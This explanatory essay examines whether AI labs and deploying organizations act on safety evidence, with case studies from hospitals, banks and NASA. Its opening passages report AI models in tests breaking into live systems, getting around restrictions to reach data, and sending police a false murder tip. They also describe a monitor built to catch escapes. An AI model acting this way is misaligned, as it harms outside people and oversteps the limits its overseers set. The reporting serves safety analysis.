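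Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had treated the setting as a simulation. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic later added two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. When researchers edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model still attacked. The explanation affects how hard the problem is to fix, because closing an open connection is much easier than changing how a model behaves.

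Over the following weeks, Anthropic built an automatic monitor, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under stricter rules. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work.

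The next cases came from ordinary tasks in which nobody had asked the model to attack anything. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while working on an assignment to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

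Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes this case along with others in which Claude exploited a software flaw or got around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged these actions much less severe than the break-ins, and their effects minimal. Yet it responded more broadly, turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

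The milder incidents probably led to a wider restriction because they showed that the problem went beyond tests in which a model is ordered to attack. This was also Anthropic's third such disclosure in ten weeks. Anthropic announced the suspension in the same report as the incidents, so public reaction to that report can't have caused the suspension, although Anthropic may have expected a reaction. The Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026) writes that Anthropic found these cases in a review it had begun in July, which suggests that OpenAI's disclosure was still having an effect in October.

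The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, made a similar change after a cybersecurity test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests.

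### Safeguards added without an incident

Some changes have come without any public failure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed a danger threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway and described them as precautionary and provisional. Some of these safeguards made the model's weights harder to steal. Others were meant to stop people from using the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic expected them to block only a very narrow range of questions.

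A written framework made a difference here because it had set out the safeguards in advance, so Anthropic didn't have to design a response while deciding whether the evidence was strong enough. But Anthropic also wrote the threshold, which it can change, ran its own tests and judged the results. Its framework later met only about a third of the criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied. Under the framework, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which gives outsiders more to examine.

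An outside review can also lead to change. OpenAI extended its monitoring of training runs in 2026 after METR had examined its monitoring system.

### Evidence, incidents and cheap fixes

| Change | What the lab already had | What came before the change | What the fix required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts and related research | Release to all users | About a day to restore the old version |
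| Anthropic stops cybersecurity tests | Unexamined records going back to April | OpenAI's disclosure | Pausing its own tests |
| Anthropic turns off internet access in internal evaluations | Cases from its own review | Two earlier disclosures of its own | Accepting less realistic tests |
| Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Tests that couldn't rule out danger | No public incident | Using measures already in its policy |

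Three of the four changes followed a release or a public incident. An incident is also evidence, so this pattern doesn't show that labs respond only to embarrassment. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to everyone, it learned how the model behaved in far more conversations than the small A/B test had covered.

Anthropic's July search is a better test of what an incident adds. Anthropic could have run it a month earlier and found some of the same break-ins, because OpenAI's disclosure contained no information about whether Anthropic's test environments were secure. The disclosure made the search a priority, and city officials in the nudge trials said that what they needed most was for their leaders to make the work a priority.

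The published cases also give a distorted picture of how labs usually work. OpenAI's launch process includes safety tests that can block a release. If a model fails one and staff fix the problem, outsiders may never hear about it. Evidence alone may therefore change models much more often than the table suggests. Outsiders are also unlikely to hear about a finding that a lab ignored if no visible harm followed. Four cases from two labs can't show how common either outcome is.

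The fixes in the table were less disruptive than giving up a new model. OpenAI already had an older version of GPT-4o to restore, and Anthropic could turn off internet access without taking anything away from its customers. Pausing training and reassigning teams must have been more disruptive for Anthropic, so not all the changes labs make are trivial. But no lab in these cases permanently gave up a major model because of a safety finding.

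Suspending live internet access makes the tests safer, but it also makes them less like real use, and a model may find it easier to recognize them as tests. Anthropic acknowledges that testers have to weigh this loss of realism against the risk to outsiders. Because the results may be less informative, Anthropic has good reason to treat the suspension as temporary.

In two of the cases, it helped that the finding fit an existing process. Claude Opus 4's safeguards were already in a policy, and OpenAI could add sycophancy tests to a launch review it already ran. The cities in the nudge trials likewise adopted most of the successful changes to letters they were already sending. But OpenAI also had a launch review before April 2025 and had not made its research on emotional reliance part of it. Someone with enough authority has to add a finding to the process, which is one reason it may matter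 whom safety teams report to.

### How much does competition explain?

OpenAI and Anthropic say they are adjusting their speed to the risks. Axios reports that they have released some models to selected partners first, slowed other releases and paused some training. They have also signed a joint letter on "pacing" the most advanced AI, though neither has stopped developing it. In their safety frameworks, several labs measure risk relative to what competitors have done, presumably because holding back a model achieves little if a rival has already released one just as dangerous.

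Their critics consider this reasoning part of the problem. Stelling and colleagues warn that if every lab measures itself against the others, all their standards can fall together. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that commercial competition rewards making products people enjoy using over attending to the products' wider effects. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, pointing out that the labs themselves designed them to be voluntary.

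Competition could block a precaution that every lab wants. Suppose the precaution costs a lab $10 million and saves it $20 million in expected future losses. If only one of two labs takes it, $40 million of that lab's business moves to the other.

| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab takes it | +$10 million | −$30 million |
| Lab skips it | +$40 million | 0 |

Each lab does better by skipping the precaution, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and gain nothing, although both would gain $10 million if they took it together. A lab in this position could sincerely ask for rules that bind everyone. The critics' best reply is that outsiders have to take the lab's word for the $40 million, and if customers would barely notice the precaution, competition is only an excuse for skipping it.

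The example implies that even fierce competitors will adopt precautions that don't drive customers away. Anthropic's suspension of internet access in its evaluations fits this, and so do safeguards that affect only a narrow range of questions. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update fits less well, because users in the A/B test had liked the update, though OpenAI withdrew it only after launch.

Rivalry can also help a safety finding spread. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, praised OpenAI for publishing it, and urged other labs to do similar reviews. In its report, Anthropic also listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, including that its own models hadn't needed a previously unknown software flaw to get out. A lab that competes on its reputation for safety has a reason to look for faults, but also to describe them favorably.

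### Findings that never leave the lab

A safety finding can change what the lab that made it does without reaching any other lab. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former staff, concludes that the leading labs keep some safety research to themselves. Its author is much less sure why they do so, and describes parts of the argument as speculative.

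Current and former OpenAI employees give different accounts of how much of its safety work the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of it is unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that it publishes most of its research on threats to humanity's survival. Both may be right, because French-Owen saw more work on practical problems such as abuse and self-harm. But Steven Adler, also a former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to the most extreme risks.

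Google DeepMind introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to a Financial Times report cited in the essay. Two Anthropic researchers described more freedom to publish. One said the lab's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The other said teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it.

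Many of the reasons for not publishing are ordinary. Preparing a good paper takes time that a team could spend on the next model. A detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them could help less careful developers move faster.

A lab may also withhold findings to protect itself. It may want to keep secret a method that makes its products more reliable than its rivals'. Publishing a problem without a solution can bring bad publicity, and a former policy researcher at OpenAI said that such work was much harder to get approved. The essay also suggests that a lab might hide an effective remedy that it considers too expensive, because critics would ask why it wasn't using it. The staff accounts don't confirm this last suggestion. If it is right, outsiders will mostly know about cheap remedies, which would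 partly explain why the labs' documented fixes cost so little.

Published research also has large gaps. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, using a language model to help sort them. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation or errors in medical and financial settings.

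Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons not to study or publicize such problems. But universities have no AI products to protect, and their figure was only 6%, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Part of the difficulty is that academics can seldom get the companies' records of how people use their models. A count of papers also omits any research the companies have kept private.

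In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous new capabilities. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the public description of the agreement doesn't appear to cover fixes. A lab could therefore learn from a rival that its own models may have a dangerous fault and still have to work out the fix itself.

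## Do the organizations that deploy AI act on safety evidence?

A lab that learns of a fault in its model can try to fix it. A hospital that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it and may not know what data it was trained on, so it relies on the seller for much of the evidence that the model works. But the hospital has records of what happened to its own patients, which the seller often lacks.

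A deployer also sees only its own failures. Suppose a fault in a model harms one patient in 20,000, and each hospital uses the model on 10,000 patients a year. One hospital will see a case about every two years and could easily attribute it to bad luck. Across 700 such hospitals there would be about 350 cases a year, but nobody will notice the pattern unless someone collects the reports.

Like a doctor who follows custom, a hospital is safest from blame when it does what most others do. If a case comes to light, the hospital can blame the company that sold the model and point out that hundreds of other hospitals bought it too. A hospital that had turned the same model off would have a harder time explaining a patient it missed.

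### How many hospitals check their models

In January 2025 Nong and colleagues published a national study of the models US hospitals use to make predictions, such as which patients are at high risk. According to Healthcare Dive, 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias, such as higher error rates for some groups of patients.

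*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a government follow-up by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), found that the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The table covers the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024.

| What hospitals checked | All or most models | At least a few models | Didn't know |
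|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on their own data | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias on their own data | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Performance after introduction | 58% | 79% | 18% |

In 2023, 63% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 44% had done so for bias. Nong's figures are close to these, so Nong probably counted hospitals the same way, and checking has become more thorough since. About 3 to 5% of hospitals said they had checked none of their models. Many more didn't know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. A hospital is unlikely to act on a test result that this person doesn't know about.

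Independent hospitals are less likely than hospitals in larger systems to use predictive models and to test the ones they use. In the independent group, 37% used them, compared with 86% in systems. Among hospitals that used models, 41% of independent ones had checked them for accuracy and 31% for bias, compared with 76% and 62% of those in systems. These testing figures appear to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that checked accuracy rose by ten percentage points among hospitals in systems but didn't rise among independent ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals with higher profit margins tested more often, as did those that built their own models instead of using ones from their record software supplier.

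Nong's team suggested several reasons why hospitals skip the checks, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial reward for checking, and a belief that nobody requires it (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*). Cost and lack of skill best fit the pattern of which hospitals check, but the team did not measure the causes.

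Small hospitals also have too few patients to learn much from checking a model. Suppose one has 30 cases of a disease in a year and its model catches 18 of them, or 60%. The margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so the model's true rate could be from 42% to 78%. A large system with 1,300 cases can measure the same rate to within three points. Small hospitals would have to pool their records to solve this problem, even if they had more money.

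The survey also didn't cover what hospitals did when a model failed a check, and only 51% of hospitals replied. The best evidence on how hospitals respond to bad results comes from one widely used model.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* says Epic built and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had properly tested it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* describes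 an investigation that found Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms.

In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. The team measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, a figure known as the area under the curve (AUC). Random guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, but the team found 63%, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI).

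Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. It identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way can be scored as correct for flagging patients whom doctors have already begun to treat. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though its analysis wasn't wrong.

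The model raised alerts in 6,971 of the stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. It missed the other 1,709 cases, or 67%. Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or about one in 38 of all alerts. That figure matters most to a hospital, because an alert about a patient already on treatment adds little.

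Epic replied that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at one health system using the model and by 7% at another. A poor predictor could still save lives if its alerts made staff more watchful, but only a comparison with similar hospitals that didn't use the model could show that it caused the declines.

### What Epic and the hospitals changed

Outside evidence led Epic to revise its sepsis model, and the company released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

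Hospitals responded less consistently. Some turned the alerts off, and in others doctors learned to ignore them, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model, while more than 100 organizations were still using the first, according to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has established why so many stayed with the first version. Training the new one takes staff, which would be an obstacle for smaller organizations.

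The second version also reached hundreds of hospitals before anyone outside Epic had reported testing it across several health systems. Wong and colleagues reported such a test, covering 227,091 patient visits, in February 2026.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
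| Patients above that score who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but a hospital can't safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had set its alarm at Emory's score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, probably far fewer. The first version's performance also varied between hospitals. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A good result elsewhere is therefore a reason to try a model, but the hospital still needs to check it on its own patients.

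All four health systems had trained the new version on their own records, so the results may not hold for hospitals that skip this step. The study wasn't designed to test whether the model reduces deaths. Ideally, Wong and colleagues would have run both versions silently before either could influence treatment, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. Hospitals can run such a test much more easily before a model becomes part of their routine.

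### Security precautions that organizations already knew

Hospitals had to wait years for good evidence about the sepsis model, but organizations facing AI-assisted cyberattacks mostly have the evidence already. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said such attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses quickly, cheaply and continuously. None of the weaknesses were new, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

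The agency's job includes promoting those practices, and it probably hears less about unnoticed attacks. But the labs' own accidents suggest the same thing. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that when AI models broke into real organizations during tests in 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. The victims of such attacks may not use AI at all, so these cases show how organizations treat known precautions, not how they choose models.

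The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) questioned 2,112 UK businesses in late 2025, before the rise in attacks. 72% said their senior managers treated security as a high priority, but only 47% used two-factor login, a basic precaution that requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Only 31% had a board member responsible for security. Officials in the nudge trials thought that making adoption a priority would help most, but many businesses in this survey that called security a high priority still did not use two-factor login.

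Lack of knowledge explains some of this, but less than it first appears. Only 17% of businesses recognized Cyber Essentials, the government's certification scheme for basic security, and 5% held the certificate. However, 24% said they had controls in all five areas the scheme covers, so some firms had evidently taken the precautions without knowing about the scheme.

Many firms may have learned from experience that breaches are cheap. Among surveyed businesses that had noticed a breach in the past year, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and only about 5% put that cost above £4,000. Very expensive attacks are too rare for the survey to measure well, according to its report. If a firm expects a serious breach to cost £4,000, a £1,000-a-year precaution pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of one by at least 25 percentage points. If the firm expects a cost of £200,000,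 a cut of half a percentage point is enough.

A firm that judges risk by its own past will therefore tend to skip the precaution. AI makes the past a worse guide, because an agent can take only minutes to find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Even among businesses that had suffered a breach, only 61% reported doing anything to prevent another.

The other common explanation is a lack of money. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed. One small health and social care business told the survey's interviewers that it couldn't just spend £18,000 on new computers. But a lack of money explains old equipment better than missing two-factor login, which many services include at no extra charge.

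Precautions against the risks of AI itself were even rarer. About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of those had security practices for managing its risks. The 24% would probably be higher without the firms that were only considering AI.

### Do buyers use safety test results?

Few businesses check what they buy for security risks. In the same survey, 15% of all businesses and 48% of large ones had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. An organization choosing an AI model could use published safety tests for part of such a review.

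Suppose a tester runs three models through 25 scenarios, with the same number of runs in each, and finds that model A cheats in 1% of runs, model B in 4% and model C in 60%. A buyer should take the gap between B and C more seriously than the gap between A and B, which a single scenario could explain. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. As with the sepsis model, the leading candidates would still need to be tested on the buyer's own work.

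There is no good public evidence on whether buyers choose models based on outside test results. The survey that Chang and colleagues used asked about who built each hospital's models and how the hospital checked them, but not about whether outside test results influenced its choice.

Hospitals' purchases suggest that convenience matters a lot. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from their record software company. Among hospitals with the leading company's software, 90% used predictive models, compared with 50% of the others. A model that comes with the existing system needs little new work, just as cities needed little new work to revise letters they were already sending. Hospitals are now buying generative AI, which writes text, in the same way. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that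 31.5% already had it built into their record software in 2024.

Safety test results may matter even if most buyers never read them. In baseball, a few teams that valued on-base percentage could raise the price every team paid for it. If several large banks or health systems refused to buy agents that often cheat, sellers would have a reason to reduce cheating for all their customers, although they might respond by training models to pass the published tests. Researchers could test whether buyers care about safety results by showing them to a random half of a group of organizations about to choose a model, then comparing what the two halves buy.

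## Does it help if safety staff report directly to the top?

Suppose an evaluator at an AI lab finds, a week before a launch, that the new model gives dangerous answers in some languages. If the evaluator reports to the manager in charge of the launch, that manager hears about it first. He can pass the finding up unchanged, call it preliminary, ask for more tests that will finish after the launch, or drop it. He needn't be dishonest to do any of this. His reputation depends on the launch, and he decides the evaluator's next raise. Sialkot's cutters had similar reasons to understate the new die's benefits.

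With a direct reporting line, the safety team bypasses that manager, and the chief executive or the board decides the team's budget and promotions.

The argument against having safety staff report directly to the top is that people outside a team learn about its decisions late. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model may hear about a risky change in time to object. One who reports to the board may see only the finished model, when a change would take months of work. The team can also dismiss outsiders as not understanding the project, and may stop telling them things.

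Logic alone can't settle whether a direct line helps, because the answer depends on how these effects trade off, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each manager passes a finding on intact 80% of the time. Safety staff inside the team notice 90% of problems in time, but their findings go through three managers, so 46% of problems (0.9 × 0.8³) are reported to the top. Staff outside the team notice only 60% in time, but their findings go through one manager, so 48% (0.6 × 0.8) are. If staff inside the team could also report through the one-manager route, and the two routes failed independently, the figure would be about 81%.

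### Thirteen banks in a crisis

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested hundreds of banks at once. Some had a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees all of a bank's risks. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares how 372 US banks were run in 2006 with their shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008. It examines reporting lines at only 85 of the banks, mostly large ones, because smaller banks seldom publish this information.

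Shares in the 85 banks fell by an average of 26%. The table compares banks with each reporting line to the rest, after adjusting for size, capital, earlier returns and other differences. The intervals are calculated from the study's published t-statistics.

| The risk officer reported to | Banks | Difference in 18-month return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 points higher (7 to 41 higher) |
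| The chief executive | 6 | 28 points lower (0 to 55 lower) |

At these banks, reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the board went with opposite results, although people who recommend a direct reporting line often treat the two as equally good. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who is pursuing growth may not want to hear from the person trying to limit its risks. In that case, the officer reports to the manager whom the officer's findings inconvenience most. High rank didn't solve the problem, since all six officers who reported to the chief executive also sat on their bank's executive board.

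Thirteen banks is a very small sample, however. In a group of six, one bank that loses 90% instead of 30% lowers the average by ten points. The main calculation also used 16 variables to explain the returns of only 85 banks, so chance could have strongly affected the result. The pattern still held in several checks, including one that measured profit instead of share returns and one that accounted for how each bank had done in the 1998 financial crisis.

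The same study offers a hint that some banks adopted risk committees only on paper. Having a board committee devoted to risk was associated with a return about 31 points lower, while each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with a return about 5 points higher. A bank whose committee met four times, which was typical, therefore did worse than a similar bank with no committee, and only banks whose committees met at least seven times did better. These figures rest on about 20 committees, so the exact threshold means little.

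### An index of risk officers' standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had more data but asked a broader question. They followed 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, and scored each one every year from 1994 to 2009 on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
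- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's.

They combined the six parts using principal component analysis, which weights each one so that the total captures as much of the difference among banks as possible.

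None of the six is a reporting line. Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 draft of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which covered 74 banks, recorded whether the main risk committee of managers reported to the board or to the chief executive. But the records didn't include this in about a quarter of cases, and the researchers counted those as reporting to the chief executive. Because this could bias the measure, they left it out of the main index and used it only in an alternative version. The main index therefore provides evidence about giving risk staff standing and experienced overseers, but almost none about the reporting line.

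The main measure of danger was tail risk, a bank's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk in the next year was about 4.4% or 4.1%, depending on the method. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it.

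Aebi and colleagues had warned that powerful risk officers might hold back a bank's performance in good times. Ellul and Yerramilli found no sign of this. Banks with a higher risk management index were more profitable over the whole period, and their shareholders did about as well as those of other banks in ordinary years.

### Do cautious banks simply hire strong risk officers?

A board that dislikes risk may lend carefully and also pay its risk officer well. The bank would then do well in a crisis even if the risk officer had done nothing. Kirschenmann (2011) raised this problem in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, a conference discussion of Aebi and colleagues' study, and asked how well their data captured the risks each bank was taking. Aebi and colleagues measured reporting lines before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused them.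 But they acknowledged that they couldn't isolate differences in reporting lines that were unrelated to a bank's caution.

Ellul and Yerramilli found evidence that a bank's caution shapes both how much risk it takes and how strong its risk management is. Banks with the worst losses in the 1998 crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade. If they had learned from their losses, they would have strengthened it more than other banks did, but they didn't. Some banks seem to have a lasting taste for risk and to keep their risk staff weak to match.

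To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any constant habit of caution. The link between the index and tail risk remained. But a bank that becomes more cautious, perhaps after a scare, can promote its risk officer and cut its risky lending in the same year. They therefore used changes in the index at similar banks to predict changes at each bank, reasoning that banks partly follow their peers. One scare can frighten a whole group of peers, however, which weakens this test. They concluded that changing attitudes can't explain the entire result, though they called it very difficult to separate the two explanations.

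The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible by requiring banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and that committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already had these arrangements, and also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it.

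Neither the committees nor the risk officers reduced risk. One of the two methods gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but it didn't fall more at the banks that had to make appointments than at the others.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whom each risk officer really reported to, so they tested whether having a risk officer mattered, not whether the reporting line did. Their result is also compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, because a bank could satisfy the law by giving someone the title, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index rose with the officer's pay and rank. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, four fifths of the yearly records show a risk officer or equivalent, but only one fifth show one among the five best-paid executives. The law also mainly affected banks that had chosen not to appoint a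 risk officer, and these had the least reason to listen to the person they hired. It was easier to change how banks talked about risk, and the average number of times the word "risk" appeared in a bank's annual report rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015.

Risk officers can also come to share the aims of the people they are supposed to restrain. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that risk officers encouraged banks to buy new and complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. Many wanted to earn the most profit for each unit of risk, and derivatives let a bank move closer to its permitted limits. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell adds that other managers may have become less careful once someone else was responsible for risk.

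### Why practitioners doubted the line

Several large banks moved their risk officers under the chief executive during the crisis. For *Reporting for duty*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, Davies interviewed risk managers and advisers about the change, and many expected little from it. A risk officer at one global bank, who reported to the finance director, called the reporting line "largely irrelevant" as long as he sat on the management board and his colleagues took his views into account. The head of risk at Goldman Sachs also reported to the finance director, and the bank had lost much less on risky mortgages than most of its rivals.

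Others disagreed, including Carl-Johan Granvik, the risk officer at the Nordic bank Nordea. He reported to the chief executive and thought he would struggle to make his case from two or three ranks lower. Both he and the skeptics want the risk officer to be present when managers decide, but they differ on whether that requires a formal reporting line.

The examples on both sides are weak evidence. Goldman Sachs is one bank, and its risk staff may have had influence for reasons unrelated to whom they reported to. Davies also lists Lehman Brothers among the banks that had made the risk officer report to the chief executive. Lehman collapsed in September 2008, but it already owned the assets that ruined it when it made the change. JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk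 Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012).

Senior managers can also hear a warning and not act on it. In their 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac. He tried to alert senior managers to the dangers of subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, but couldn't restrain those managers.

### NASA after Columbia

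The US space agency NASA went further than most banks and gave its safety staff a say in decisions. In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but the managers running the mission didn't try to get them. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget also controlled its technical rules, and that the safety staff depended on them for money. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide every request to waive one. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In the version NASA eventually adopted, engineering,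 safety and medical specialists work alongside each project but answer to their own chain of command, up to the head of the agency. As in the two-route arrangement in the invented example, the specialists hear about problems early and don't depend on the project manager to pass them on.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety used their independence to recommend against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. Michael Griffin, who led the agency, heard their objections but decided to launch, and Discovery returned safely. The two men hadn't appealed his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the foam damaged the shuttle.

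That safe return is weak evidence that Griffin was right, and treating it as proof would be outcome bias. But the separate chain did ensure that in 2006 the person with the power to stop the launch knew exactly who objected and why. In 2003 the engineers' worry never got past the mission's managers.

The shuttle's later record can't show whether the reform made flights safer. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the remaining 22. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been (111/113)²², or about 68%. NASA also changed the tank, inspected the shuttle in orbit and planned rescues, so even a clearer improvement would have had several possible causes.

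### Analysts who answer to the owner

Sports teams have tried different reporting lines too, though nobody has compared them systematically. At the Oakland Athletics, the analyst Paul DePodesta worked for the general manager, Billy Beane. Beane read the analysis himself and decided which players to sign, even over his scouts' objections.

In January 2016 the Cleveland Browns, a football team, hired DePodesta as chief strategy officer, reporting to the owner. The team lost 31 of its next 32 games, partly because it was trading current strength for future players. In 2019 the Browns chose Freddie Kitchens as head coach, although DePodesta reportedly preferred Kevin Stefanski. They fired Kitchens after one season and hired Stefanski. DePodesta could take his advice directly to the owner, but he didn't have the final say.

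Reporting directly to the owner helps even less with quick decisions, such as whether to punt on fourth down. An analyst who has prepared the coach beforehand can do more than one who explains the mistake to the owner afterward. An AI lab makes both slow and quick decisions. Its board has time to consider whether to release a model, but researchers make hundreds of small choices during training that the board never sees.

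### OpenAI puts safety under research

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety organization under a research lead for the second time in less than two years. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, relays a Wired report about a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new position of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving.

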